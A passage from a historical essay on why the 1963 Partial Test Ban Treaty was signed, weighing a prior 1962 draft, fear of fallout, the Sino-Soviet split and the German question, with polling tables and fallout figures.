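| Peaceful explosions | Allowed if the three original parties agree, or under rules in an annex | Banned in the same environments as weapon tests |
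| Inspectors or monitoring body | None | None |
| Withdrawal | On listed grounds, after calling a conference of the parties; the procedure takes up to about 120 days | On a party's own judgement that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests; three months' notice |
| Amendment | Two-thirds of the parties, including the original three | A majority, including the original three |
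| Accession | Other states join through one government that keeps the treaty | Other states join through Washington, London or Moscow |
| Start | On a date still to be agreed | When the three original parties have ratified |

The most important clause, which defined the treaty's scope, hardly changed from the 1962 draft. That draft already included the rule about debris, for example, which was meant to stop a government from covering a bomb with a little earth and calling the test underground.

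The Soviet delegation insisted on banning peaceful explosions. It said it was already allowing the West to continue testing underground and did not want to extend that right to the other environments. Kennedy gave way, though he knew the Atomic Energy Commission would object. In return, the Western delegations asked for an easier amendment procedure, hoping that a later amendment would permit such explosions.

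Negotiators took two days to settle the withdrawal clause. The Americans had deliberately made leaving difficult in the 1962 version. A government would have had to cite a violation or a test that threatened its security, whether by a country outside the treaty or an unknown one, and then explain itself to a conference. In 1963 Gromyko argued that no clause was needed, since any sovereign state could leave a treaty. The Western delegates still wanted to list the grounds, including tests by other countries, but Soviet negotiators resisted wording that pointed too plainly at China. The Americans then suggested "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which everyone could accept, and the conference requirement was dropped.

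The change to accession solved a diplomatic problem. Washington did not recognise East Germany, and Moscow did not recognise the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Because three governments each kept a copy, either regime could sign in a capital that recognised it. As a result, the treaty has no single agreed list of parties.

None of these changes had much to do with Cuba. The negotiators argued about engineering projects, China and diplomatic recognition, and the final treaty was still recognisably the draft of August 1962. The case that the treaty's content came from earlier diplomacy is therefore very strong.

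### The ban on weapons in orbit

The main features of the resolution on orbital weapons also predated the crisis. On 5 September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech at South Bend, Indiana, that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. A week later, at Rice University in Texas, Kennedy spoke of keeping such weapons out of space. In an internal order of 2 October, National Security Action Memorandum 192, he approved the ban by declaration.

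Gilpatric had thus publicly stated the American intention a year before Resolution 1884 welcomed it alongside the Soviet one, which was not stated until Gromyko's speech of September 1963. The idea of doing without inspectors also predated October 1962, since the partial test ban draft would have required the United States to accept a promise about outer space that it could not yet verify.

As with the test ban, the American decisions of 1962 explain the agreement's terms but not why Moscow changed its mind about them.

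### What a ready text can explain

The existing draft does explain why the Moscow talks moved quickly. The negotiators could begin with clauses that Washington and London had already approved, and they did not have to design a control organisation, a task that had occupied their predecessors for more than three years. The draft also explains why the treaty covered three environments, whereas Eisenhower's and Kennedy's earlier offers had covered only the atmosphere.

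The draft had been available for more than ten months before the Moscow talks began, so its existence does not explain why the Soviet Union refused in August 1962 but agreed in July 1963. The revisions of July 1963 did not remove Kuznetsov's objections either. The treaty left underground testing just as lawful as the draft would have done. Its first article says that this is "without prejudice" to a later ban on all tests, but the preamble of the 1962 draft had already expressed confidence that a partial ban would lead to a comprehensive one. Any objection to legalising underground tests therefore still applied in July 1963.

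Khrushchev tried to play down the reversal. In his speech of 2 July 1963 he said that the Soviet Union had proposed the same partial ban before and that the West had blocked it by demanding inspections. Jacobson and Stein found no such offer in the record of the negotiations. Until June 1963 Moscow had always insisted that a partial ban come with a halt to underground tests, as it did in March 1960 and November 1961, but that summer it dropped the condition.

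The draft also left the United States free to pursue a comprehensive ban. On 14 June 1963, senior American officials decided that the delegation to Moscow should still give priority to a comprehensive treaty, and most of their preparations were for one. A few weeks earlier, 34 senators had sponsored a resolution to offer the Soviet Union a partial ban again. Kennedy worried that it might weaken the effort to get a comprehensive one. The partial draft became the basis of the treaty only after the Soviet side refused to discuss anything wider.

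Defenders of the drafting explanation can reasonably answer that Kuznetsov's refusal in August 1962 may have been an opening position. The West had never before made an offer that covered all three environments without inspectors, and Moscow had only seven weeks to consider it before the crisis began. Jacobson and Stein suspect that Soviet leaders hoped to finish their test series that autumn and then announce their own halt during the General Assembly, which would have put pressure on the West to follow. If so, the refusal was partly a matter of timing, and Moscow might eventually have accepted the draft without any missiles in Cuba. But that argument depends on Moscow's calculations about testing and its rivals, and the wording of a Western draft is not evidence of those calculations.

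## The case that fear of fallout produced the treaty

The 1963 treaty bans the tests that spread radioactive debris around the world but allows underground tests, which trap most of it. On one reading, the treaty's purpose was to stop fallout. Protest against fallout had been growing since 1954, and by the early 1960s it had made open-air testing an embarrassment that all three governments wanted to end. The political scientists Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), call the treaty "a direct response to growing public and scientific concern". The historians Robert Divine, Lawrence Wittner and Toshihiro Higuchi, who have each written at length about the controversy, all credit public alarm with a large part in turning governments toward a ban.

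### How fallout reaches people

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter, radioactive ones, and the fireball carries them upward. If the fireball touches the ground, it also draws up soil, and the heaviest particles fall within hours. Rain brings down most of the finer debris from small bombs within weeks. Megaton explosions push debris into the stratosphere, where it can circle the earth for a year or more, so a Soviet test in the Arctic could add to the radioactivity of milk in New York.

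Strontium-90 loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. It settles on pasture and crops and passes into milk, vegetables and cereals. Because it behaves chemically like calcium, it ends up in bone, where its radiation can cause cancer. Children absorb the most because their bones are growing. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it reaches people mainly through fresh milk, and it collects in the thyroid gland. Carbon-14 forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike nitrogen in the air. Plants take it in as carbon dioxide, and it then enters all food. Its half-life is about 5,700 years, so it exposes people to small doses for many generations.

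The tests of 1961 and 1962 raised these levels sharply. Only the fission part of a bomb's energy produces strontium-90. Soviet atmospheric tests released 25 megatons of fission energy in 1961 and 60 in 1962, and American tests in the Pacific added 16 in 1962. Scientists measured the result in strontium units, or picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. American food contained 4 to 8 units in 1961 and 8 to 13 in 1962. Government scientists expected up to 50 in 1963, but levels in the diet stayed below their forecast. The national average for milk peaked at 32 in June 1963, a month before the Moscow talks. The concentration in adult bone peaked in 1965, according to *Strontium-90 in food and bone from fallout*. Iodine-131 had disappeared from American milk by May 1963.

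Estimates of the harm came much later. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study, which tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout* puts the average American's dose from fallout taken into the body at 400 microsieverts, about what natural radiation delivers in two months. Across the whole population that comes to 66,000 person-sieverts, which would mean about 3,300 deaths on the common assumption of one fatal cancer for every 20 person-sieverts. This lower figure leaves out debris from the Nevada test site and radiation from outside the body. By the same estimates, carbon-14 and caesium-137 contributed most to the dose, although the public argument had been mainly about strontium-90.

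### From the Lucky Dragon to the United Nations

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Debris fell on 236 Marshall Islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died within the year. On 2 April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement", under which the nuclear powers would stop testing at once and leave the harder questions of production and stockpiles for later. His plan separated testing from general disarmament, as later proposals for a stand-alone test ban also did.

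The Eisenhower administration considered halting nuclear tests that spring. In May, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (quoted in Burr and Montford). In June, after an official study, he decided against a ban.

Protest movements grew in several countries. In Japan more than 30 million people had signed petitions against the hydrogen bomb by the summer of 1955. In Britain the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, led marches each Easter between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. American campaigners, including the magazine editor Norman Cousins, founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in 1957. In November 1961 Women Strike for Peace brought mothers onto the streets of dozens of American cities to protest about contaminated milk. The historian Jacob Darwin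 Hamblin recounts in *Two faces of the Limited Test Ban Treaty* that the chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than nine thousand scientists for a petition to the United Nations.

In 1956, Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. Graham (1989) argues in *The Politics of Failure*, a study of American opinion on arms control, that the proposal hurt Stevenson because voters thought it meant the United States would stop alone. Eisenhower, who had confidential State Department polls on the subject, stressed that any halt must bind the Soviet Union and allow inspection, and he won 41 states.

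For several years the American government answered the protests with measures short of a ban. Eisenhower promised not to build bigger hydrogen bombs and agreed to scientific studies of fallout. Test-ban talks began only in October 1958, more than four years after Bravo. By then a test in Nevada had shown that the United States could explode bombs underground, so it had less to lose by giving up tests in the atmosphere. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the leading opponent of a ban, had also left office.

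Even so, public pressure over fallout probably helped bring about the 1958 moratorium, four years before the missile crisis. The Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission and Britain all opposed Eisenhower's offer to suspend tests, but according to two histories that Graham cites, opinion abroad helped win over the State Department.

At the United Nations, the non-aligned states kept up Nehru's campaign with mixed results. In October 1961 the General Assembly appealed to the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, but Soviet forces exploded it three days later. In November 1962 the Assembly condemned all nuclear tests.

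### What Americans told the pollsters

Graham collected 42 national and 18 state polls and found that most Americans wanted their country to keep testing nuclear weapons as long as the Soviet Union was free to, but that most also wanted an agreement that would stop both. In a 1955 survey, 80 percent said that the United States should continue its hydrogen bomb tests and 15 percent said that it should stop. The interviewers then asked the 80 percent about an agreement among all countries, including Russia, to stop testing, and 62 percent of that group called it a good idea. Adding the 15 percent who already wanted to stop gives a majority of about 65 percent for a joint ban.

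Support for halting tests therefore depended heavily on the wording of the question. A chart in the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* shows support dropping from 64 percent in 1957 to 28 percent in 1958, but Gallup had asked about all nations in 1957 and about the United States alone in 1958. The table lists the Coalition's Gallup results for 1957, 1958 and 1963 alongside state polls from Graham's collection.

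| Date and poll | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1957, Gallup | If all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop testing, should the US agree too? | 64% yes, 28% no |
| April 1958, Gallup | Should the US stop its nuclear tests? | 28% yes, 60% no |
| May 1958, Minnesota | Should the US hold this year's Pacific tests or cancel them? | 62% hold, 24% cancel |
| March 1960, Minnesota | Would starting tests again this year be a good idea or a poor one? | 28% good, 51% poor |
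| September 1961, Minnesota | Do you approve of the US resuming tests after Russia did? | 89% approve |
| November 1961, Iowa | Should the US resume testing in the atmosphere? | 55% yes, 32% no |
| April 1962, Iowa | The same | 61% yes, 23% no |
| August 1963, Gallup | Should the Senate approve the partial ban? | 61% yes, 18% no |
| October 1963, Iowa | Do you favour the US signing the treaty? | 69% favour, 13% oppose |

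Fallout worried people but did not turn most of them against testing. In April 1957, 52 percent told Gallup that it was a real danger. In November 1961, during the largest Soviet test series up to that time, 61 percent thought there was not yet enough fallout in the air to harm anyone. Graham calculates that in polls between 1958 and 1963, only 10 to 20 percent of the public gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop tests or for supporting a ban.

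Support for a joint ban was about as high in 1957 as in 1963, and Graham finds little evidence that the missile crisis changed it. The comparison is rough because the 1957 question covered all tests and the 1963 question covered a partial treaty. Graham also lists no poll between November 1959 and July 1963 that asked people whether they wanted a joint ban, so a brief rise after the crisis could have gone unrecorded. The August 1963 result overstates enthusiasm for the treaty because, according to Graham, Gallup put the question only to the 77 percent who had heard of the agreement. Firm supporters were therefore just under half of all adults. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek 1970) reports another survey in which 47 percent of women and 22 percent of men had no opinion of the treaty or had not heard of it.

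The crisis also did not leave Americans more afraid of war, so if fear of war drove the diplomacy of 1963, it was the leaders' fear. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) reports that 28 percent of residents interviewed in two Illinois communities in the spring of 1962 said "the atomic bomb or fallout" had been on their minds in the past week, and that 65 percent said so around the time of the crisis. But by April 1963 only 24 percent of Americans expected a world war within five years, compared with 53 percent in September 1961. Kennedy's approval rating also rose and then fell, from 61 percent to about 75 after the crisis and then to below 60 by the autumn of 1963. He had lost much of the popularity he gained over Cuba by the time the Senate voted on the treaty.

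### How much the fallout explanation can carry

The terms of the treaty are the best argument for the fallout explanation. The preamble refers to ending "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The treaty bans the explosions that cause most of that contamination, along with any others that spread radioactive debris across borders, but it sets no limit on the weapons themselves. Governments whose main aim was to slow the arms race would hardly have chosen those terms. The protests also faded after 1963, although the arms race continued and the tests moved underground. The title of *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons from 1963 to 1980, describes the change.

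The treaty can also be explained as a ban on the tests that were easy to detect. The debris that alarmed the public also let other countries detect the tests, so both explanations predict nearly the same treaty. The Brazilian delegate who suggested a partial ban in July 1962 gave both reasons. A test far out in space would have dropped little fallout on anyone and would have been hard to detect, so the ban on tests in space fits neither explanation well. Kennedy (1963) opened his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* with the arms race and called the treaty the first concrete result of 18 years of effort to limit it. That is some evidence against the fallout explanation, though Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and so had reason to present the treaty as a matter of security.

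Hamblin doubts that health mattered much to the governments. All three hurried to finish their tests before the 1958 moratorium, and the United States alone exploded 72 bombs that year. In 1962, after years of negotiations on how to stop testing, they put more debris into the air than ever before. Hamblin concludes that scientific arguments about harm had a "tiny impact", but that governments did respond to the political problem that fallout caused them. Public fear of fallout could therefore still have helped produce the treaty, because leaders could find the protests politically damaging without believing that fallout was dangerous.

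Graham's polls are a weaker objection than they seem. Only a minority named fallout as their reason for supporting a ban, but someone who answered "peace" may also have worried about fallout in milk. Graham also argues that leaders usually mistake the views of politically active people for those of the public. If so, a small, vocal movement could have influenced Eisenhower and Kennedy even though most voters wanted testing to continue.

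Timing is a more serious problem. The protests were already strong in 1954 and 1957, when there was no treaty, and in September 1961 Khrushchev turned down an atmospheric ban that would have ended most fallout. Defenders of the fallout explanation can reply that public pressure determined which agreement was worth having, even if it did not determine when. A ban on open-air tests would stop the fallout that was reaching children's milk while letting the laboratories keep testing underground. It was also easier to ratify than a comprehensive ban, which Graham reports was ten votes short in a private survey of senators in the spring of 1963. On this view, fallout made a partial ban valuable to Western politicians, but something else made it possible in 1963.

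The reply works less well for Moscow. Khrushchev faced no free press, elections or marches, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov's private objections did not stop the tests of 1961 and 1962. Soviet leaders did care about opinion abroad, especially in Asia and Africa, and had been calling for a test ban since 1955 to win it over. But they had ignored that opinion when they exploded the 50-megaton bomb, and it was no stronger in July 1963 than it had been a year earlier. When the Minnesota Poll asked in August 1963 why Russia was now willing to sign terms it had previously refused, only 2 percent of respondents mentioned fallout, while 28 percent, the largest group, said that Russia was afraid of China.

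## The case that the Soviet quarrel with China decided it

Averell Harriman, the under secretary of state who led the American delegation in Moscow, also thought Khrushchev was willing to sign because of his quarrel with China. During the test ban talks, Harriman cabled Washington that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was his battle with the Chinese communists, and that Khrushchev meant to use the treaty against them. If nearly every country signed, China would stand out for refusing to cooperate. A second version of the argument is that by 1963 Khrushchev had little left to lose in his relations with China, so he could accept an agreement that Chinese leaders were bound to denounce.

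### From alliance to open quarrel

In October 1957 the Soviet Union and China made an agreement on new military technology. According to the Chinese government, Moscow cancelled it on 20 June 1959 and refused to hand over a sample atomic bomb and the data for making one. Beijing made this claim public on 15 August 1963, ten days after the test ban was signed. In reply, the Soviet government accused the Chinese of publishing defence secrets and distorting the facts, but did not specifically deny the charge. The political scientist Walter Clemens (1965), in *Moscow and Arms Control*, suspects that the original promise was vaguer than Beijing suggested. He also doubts the Chinese claim that Khrushchev broke it as a gift to Eisenhower, because Khrushchev's visit to the United States had not yet been arranged in June 1959. Soviet specialists left China in the summer of 1960.

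The Soviet and Chinese parties disagreed about how to deal with the West. Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" assumed that communist states could compete with capitalist states without war and make useful agreements with the more moderate ones. Chinese writers answered in 1960 that imperialists would never disarm and that negotiating disarmament with them misled the people.

Beijing also suspected that such agreements were meant to stop it from building its own bomb. By the Chinese account, Moscow told Beijing on 25 August 1962 that it had responded favourably to an American proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers would promise not to pass on weapons or the knowledge to make them, and all other countries would promise not to build any. China protested in three memoranda, the last in June 1963, and warned that it would not tolerate a treaty that took away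 its right to arm itself.

After the missile crisis, Beijing accused Khrushchev of capitulating to the United States. Moscow replied that it had sent the missiles to deter an invasion of Cuba, and that Kennedy's promise not to invade had made them unnecessary. On 14 June 1963 the Chinese party sent an open letter which, in Clemens's view, ended any hope that the party talks planned for July would succeed. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping came to Moscow for those talks early in July. On 14 July, the day before Khrushchev received Harriman, the Soviet party replied to the letter by publicly attacking the Chinese leaders. Soviet officials negotiated with both the Chinese and the Americans in Moscow for several days, but only the test ban talks with the Americans succeeded.

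### Harriman's theory

On 18 July Harriman set out what he called "a logical theory" of why Khrushchev wanted a test ban at that moment. According to *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department*, Harriman reasoned that Khrushchev could not get China to join, so he would try to isolate it by persuading as many other countries as possible to sign. Poorer countries felt strongly about nuclear testing, and China was competing with the Soviet Union for their support. The theory also explained why Khrushchev cared so much about France, which had its own bomb and was likely to refuse. If France signed, China might be the only country left outside.

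Harriman's best evidence was a conversation at the American ambassador's residence with Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*. In 1962 Zhukov had told him that world opinion would force China to join once the two superpowers agreed. Harriman now said he doubted it and asked if there was another way. Zhukov answered that "all 130 countries" should sign, after which pressure from the underdeveloped countries, particularly in Africa, would be extremely strong. Harriman thought this would give Moscow "a trump card".

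He added that the theory was "still too nebulous to accept" or to influence his negotiating tactics. He had raised China with both Khrushchev and Gromyko whenever he could, without result. Zhukov was not one of the negotiators, and he had described a way to make China sign rather than to leave it isolated.

About five days later Harriman was much more confident. He cabled that the Soviet aim of isolating China was "becoming crystal clear", and cited Soviet objections to a withdrawal clause worded against China. He inferred that Moscow wanted the pressure on Beijing to appear to come from other countries. But Khrushchev would have had reason to avoid such wording even without a plan to isolate China. Some of his colleagues were already dismayed by the public quarrel and would have disliked a joint Soviet-American rebuke to a communist state.

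Other Soviet behaviour in those days fits the theory only in part. The State Department's *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* reports that Gromyko agreed that the three powers should work together to bring in other countries, but doubted the use of adding words to show that they believed all states should join. Khrushchev did not make France's signature a condition. The Office of the Historian records that at his first meeting with Harriman he agreed to drop France from the list of original parties, though he wanted it to join later. By 23 July Harriman had instructions to prepare the Soviet side for a French refusal, and the three powers still initialled the treaty two days later. If isolating China had depended on France, Khrushchev would have had good reason to wait.

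After the signing, Moscow did use the treaty against Beijing. The State Department expected more than 100 countries to sign, and Khrushchev called the process "a referendum on all continents", according to Time's *The Nonsigners*. In September, Thomas Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reviewed that summer's Soviet statements and concluded that Moscow was using China's failure to sign to isolate it politically (*Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, 1963). But Khrushchev could have discovered this use for the treaty after deciding to sign it for other reasons.

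Chinese officials believed that the treaty was directed at them. On 22 July, before the negotiators had finished, the official Chinese news agency accused Washington of exploiting the quarrel to win Soviet help against China's nuclear programme, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*. On 31 July the Chinese government called the treaty a fraud and proposed a conference of all heads of government, along with measures that included closing foreign military bases and banning underground tests, according to Taiwan Today. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) records that a week later China's ambassador in Warsaw told his American counterpart that the treaty would consolidate a nuclear monopoly and legalise underground tests. Kuznetsov had made the same complaint about legalising underground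 tests on behalf of the Soviet Union eleven months earlier.

### Kennedy's hope of stopping the Chinese bomb

Kennedy had his own reasons for connecting the test ban with China. On 10 January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. Drawing on declassified records, Burr and Richelson (2000) report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that on 22 January Kennedy told the National Security Council that the "primary purpose" of a treaty was to halt or delay China's bomb. He expected China to be the main American opponent from the late 1960s onward. *The Monolith Cracking* (Wang 2020), a master's thesis on American policy toward the split, quotes him as saying in the following weeks that China was the "whole reason" for a test ban, which otherwise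 would not be worth the fight with Congress.

A treaty that China refused to sign could not stop it from testing, so the plan required Soviet help. Harriman wrote to Kennedy on 23 January that the superpowers together could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". In February Paul Nitze asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to make China accept a test ban. Their reply in April listed propaganda, sabotage, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air strikes on the nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought open force by the United States alone was unrealistic, and saw joint measures with Moscow as the best hope. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) comments that the Chiefs had not grasped how deep the Sino-Soviet split was, because they still assumed that Moscow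 had more influence in Beijing than Washington did.

Soviet officials declined every American approach about China's nuclear programme. In May, Bundy suggested to Dobrynin a "private and serious exchange of views" on the subject, and Dobrynin turned the conversation to the Multilateral Force. When Harriman reached Moscow, Kennedy instructed him to find out Khrushchev's views on preventing a Chinese bomb and "his willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action". Harriman (1963) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department* that Macmillan had already agreed that Harriman should raise this sensitive subject with Khrushchev alone.

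Harriman first got a full discussion on 26 July, the day after the initialling. Khrushchev said he was not concerned at all. Chinese industry was backward, he argued, and a bomb would make China's leaders "more restrained", since those without nuclear weapons always shouted loudest. Hughes suspected this calm was partly a pose. Khrushchev had been evasive when Harriman asked whether Chinese weapons might one day point at the Soviet Union, and he had urged the United States to leave Taiwan and let Beijing into the United Nations before China had the bomb.

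These exchanges are evidence against a secret bargain between the two governments over China. Kennedy signed without getting the cooperation he wanted, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. His motive also predates the missile crisis. He had tried to interest Khrushchev in the problem of a nuclear China at their Vienna summit in June 1961, and that attempt also failed.

Historians disagree about whether Washington was also trying to drive the two communist powers apart. Wang cites Gordon Chang, Noam Kochavi and Lorenz Lüthi as holding that the Kennedy administration used the test ban to do so. Wang argues that the administration wanted to benefit from the split without widening it, because Moscow could restrain Beijing only if it still had some influence there. According to the Office of the Historian, Kennedy approved a rule in 1963 that the Voice of America, the government's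 foreign broadcaster, should report the quarrel without trying to inflame it. This supports Wang's reading, but radio policy is weak evidence about the aims of a treaty. Neither reading explains why Khrushchev agreed to the test ban.

### Did the split drive the treaty or make it possible?

Clemens makes the strongest claim for China's influence on Soviet policy. He finds that from 1957 at the latest, relations with Beijing were a key determinant of Moscow's foreign policy and increasingly of its position on arms control. The wish to keep a powerful ally discouraged Moscow from making agreements with the West, while the prospect of a hostile China encouraged it to make them, and Clemens judges the second effect "much more decisive". He still ranks the East-West military balance first among the causes of Soviet policy. Writing in 1965, he had to rely on public polemics and the diplomatic record,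 without access to what Soviet leaders said to each other.

Later historians have concentrated on why the alliance broke down, and most of their explanations start with causes other than the test ban. Lüthi's *The Sino-Soviet Split*, reviewed by Xia, Mastny and colleagues in *Roundtable IX 25*, attributes the break mainly to Mao Zedong's increasingly radical ideology. Mingjiang Li (2011) argues that Mao deliberately escalated the dispute between 1962 and July 1963 to push radical programmes at home and check his rivals. According to the Wilson Center's *Two Suns in the Heavens*, Sergey Radchenko emphasises personality and the unequal way Soviet leaders treated the Chinese.

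These accounts bear on how much freedom Khrushchev had. If Li is right that Mao wanted the quarrel for domestic reasons, Khrushchev could not have ended it by refusing a treaty with Kennedy. Turning down the test ban would then have lost him an agreement and gained him little in Beijing.

The dates partly support the view that the split freed Khrushchev to sign. Wang writes that he was still wavering between the Chinese and the Americans in the first months of 1963. By 10 June, four days before the Chinese letter, he had agreed to receive Western envoys, so the letter cannot explain the decision to hold talks. It could help explain why he dropped the demand for a halt to underground tests on 2 July, when reconciliation with China looked hopeless.

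Khrushchev had been willing to offend Beijing even before the missile crisis, however. In August 1962 his government backed the American proposal on the spread of nuclear weapons, knowing that China would object. Clemens also points out that on 29 August, two days after the Western drafts, Kuznetsov offered a partial test ban with a moratorium on underground tests while talks continued, and no longer clearly tied the moratorium to general disarmament. Since Chinese opposition was not enough to stop Soviet diplomacy then, its declining importance can be only part of the reason for the final concession.

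The treaty made the quarrel worse. In August 1963 Beijing disclosed the broken agreement of 1957, and Moscow argued publicly for the first time that China should not have nuclear weapons. In one statement, Moscow mocked the idea of China "overstraining its economy" to produce a few bombs. Khrushchev must have expected an angry Chinese reaction but signed anyway, which suggests he had largely given up on keeping Beijing's goodwill. This is better evidence that the split freed him to sign than that it was his main reason for signing.

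### Whether Cuba worsened the quarrel

The missile crisis contributed indirectly to the treaty if it damaged relations between Moscow and Beijing and that damage helped Khrushchev to sign. Clemens describes "almost unrelieved deterioration" between the two communist powers from the crisis to the treaty, and steady progress between Moscow and Washington.

The Soviet letter of 14 July 1963 provides the most direct link. Chinese leaders had criticised Khrushchev for saying that Kennedy's government had shown some reason during the crisis. The Soviet party asked whether they "really think that all bourgeois governments lack all reason in everything they do". The day before the test ban talks opened, then, the two parties were arguing over whether Cuba showed that coexistence worked. A treaty would give Khrushchev a success to set against the charge that he had surrendered. After returning from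 Moscow, Harriman told reporters it was "fairly plain" that Khrushchev wanted to show the Chinese that coexistence could "produce some results", according to Realtime1960s' *Harriman Nuclear Test Ban Received in Moscow With Real Rejoicing*.

But the alliance was already failing before October 1962. Moscow had ended its nuclear aid, withdrawn its specialists, and broken off relations with Albania, China's ally in Europe. Earlier in 1962, American intelligence analysts put the chance of avoiding a definitive split that year at no better than even. China's border war with India also began in the same month as the missile crisis. The Diplomat's *Beijing Lost the Sino-Soviet Split, But That Didn't Matter in the End* (2016) calls the Soviet refusal to support China in that war the last straw, without reference to Cuba. Because the war and the missile crisis came so close together, and Mao was escalating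 the dispute for his own reasons, historians cannot easily tell how much of the later bitterness came from Cuba.

The crisis did not complete the break between Moscow and Beijing either. *The State of Sino-Soviet Relations at the New Year*, an American intelligence study from the start of 1963, still treated an open rupture between the parties as probable "sooner or later". The indirect argument is therefore most convincing as a claim about timing. Cuba gave Beijing a damaging new charge against Khrushchev and gave him another reason to want a visible success with the West. But it did not start the dispute over nuclear agreements. China sent its second memorandum against a Soviet-American deal on 20 October 1962, two days before Kennedy publicly revealed the missiles.

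## The case that the real bargain was about Germany

In the spring of 1963, American officials wanted to talk about a Chinese bomb, while Soviet officials were more worried about a West German one. The historian Marc Trachtenberg bases his explanation of the test ban treaty on that Soviet worry. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), a history of the Cold War in Europe up to 1963, he argues that the treaty was the only written part of a broader settlement, under which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons, American troops would stay there, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

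### A divided country and a possible bomb

After the Second World War the victors divided Germany into occupation zones, which became two states in 1949. The Federal Republic in the west, governed from Bonn, became an American ally, and the German Democratic Republic in the east became a Soviet one. American, British and French garrisons held the western half of Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. West Berlin depended on road, rail and air routes across East German territory, so Moscow could put pressure on the West whenever it chose. The political scientist Richard Betts, in Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, calls the isolated city a "structural time bomb" that caused three crises in the first fifteen years of the Cold War.

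Bonn refused to recognise East Germany, because recognition would mean accepting that the division was permanent. Moscow wanted the West to accept exactly that.

In 1954 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised that his country would not make nuclear weapons, and in return the Western allies let it rearm and join NATO. But the promise covered only production on West German soil, as Schrafstetter explains in *The Long Shadow of the Past*. West Germany could still acquire a bomb from someone else or help to build one abroad. Adenauer wanted to keep those options open, partly because the mere possibility of a German bomb gave him something to bargain with if the Soviet Union ever negotiated over reunification. He also maintained that the promise was binding only while the circumstances of 1954 lasted.

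In 1958 the West German parliament agreed to equip the army with missiles that could carry American nuclear warheads, which the United States kept in its custody. Macmillan was content with such arrangements "so long as the key of the cupboard is in American hands".

The Multilateral Force, the plan for a jointly crewed fleet that Kennedy took over from Eisenhower, would have given West Germany a limited share in NATO's nuclear defence, and so less reason to build a bomb with France. Some American officials feared what the Germans might do if their allies went on treating them as second-class. Schrafstetter quotes a State Department paper, "Dangers from a Psychotic Germany", which warned of "a romantic but destructive adventure with the East". Washington saw the fleet as a way to keep West Germany from getting its own bomb, but Moscow saw it as a step toward one. In June 1963 a Soviet official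 told the American disarmament agency that his government objected to "both direct and indirect control of nuclear weapons" by West Germany.

### Trachtenberg's argument

Trachtenberg argues that both superpowers could live with a divided Europe but came close to war over it because Moscow could not be sure West Germany would stay under control. If NATO kept treating West Germany more and more as an equal, the country would one day get nuclear weapons. By 1963 that prospect seemed closer, because Washington was promoting the Multilateral Force and France had signed a friendship treaty with Bonn that January.

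Each superpower had something the other wanted. The United States had enough influence over West Germany to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could stop threatening West Berlin. Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the understanding Trachtenberg thinks they reached. Both would accept a divided Germany, a divided Europe and a free West Berlin. West Germany would have no nuclear weapons, although Britain and France did. American forces would stay in West Germany, both to protect it and to keep it under control.

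West Germany had little choice but to accept an inferior nuclear status, because only the Americans could defend it and West Berlin. France was too weak to replace the United States as a protector, and Moscow opposed a strong, independent Germany.

On this reading, the test ban mattered because West Germany signed it. West Germany had made its 1954 promise to its allies, and the treaty added an obligation to the Soviet Union. The treaty also closed a loophole by barring West Germany from helping France test in the atmosphere. The American embassy in Bonn noticed this in August 1963 and suspected it was one reason some conservative West German politicians disliked the treaty.

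Trachtenberg fits Kennedy's concern about China into the same argument. A general agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons would have looked less like a measure against West Germany if China had joined it. Once it was clear that China would not join, Washington needed something else in return for keeping West Germany non-nuclear, namely Soviet acceptance of a free West Berlin.

### Germany and the bomb in the talks of 1963

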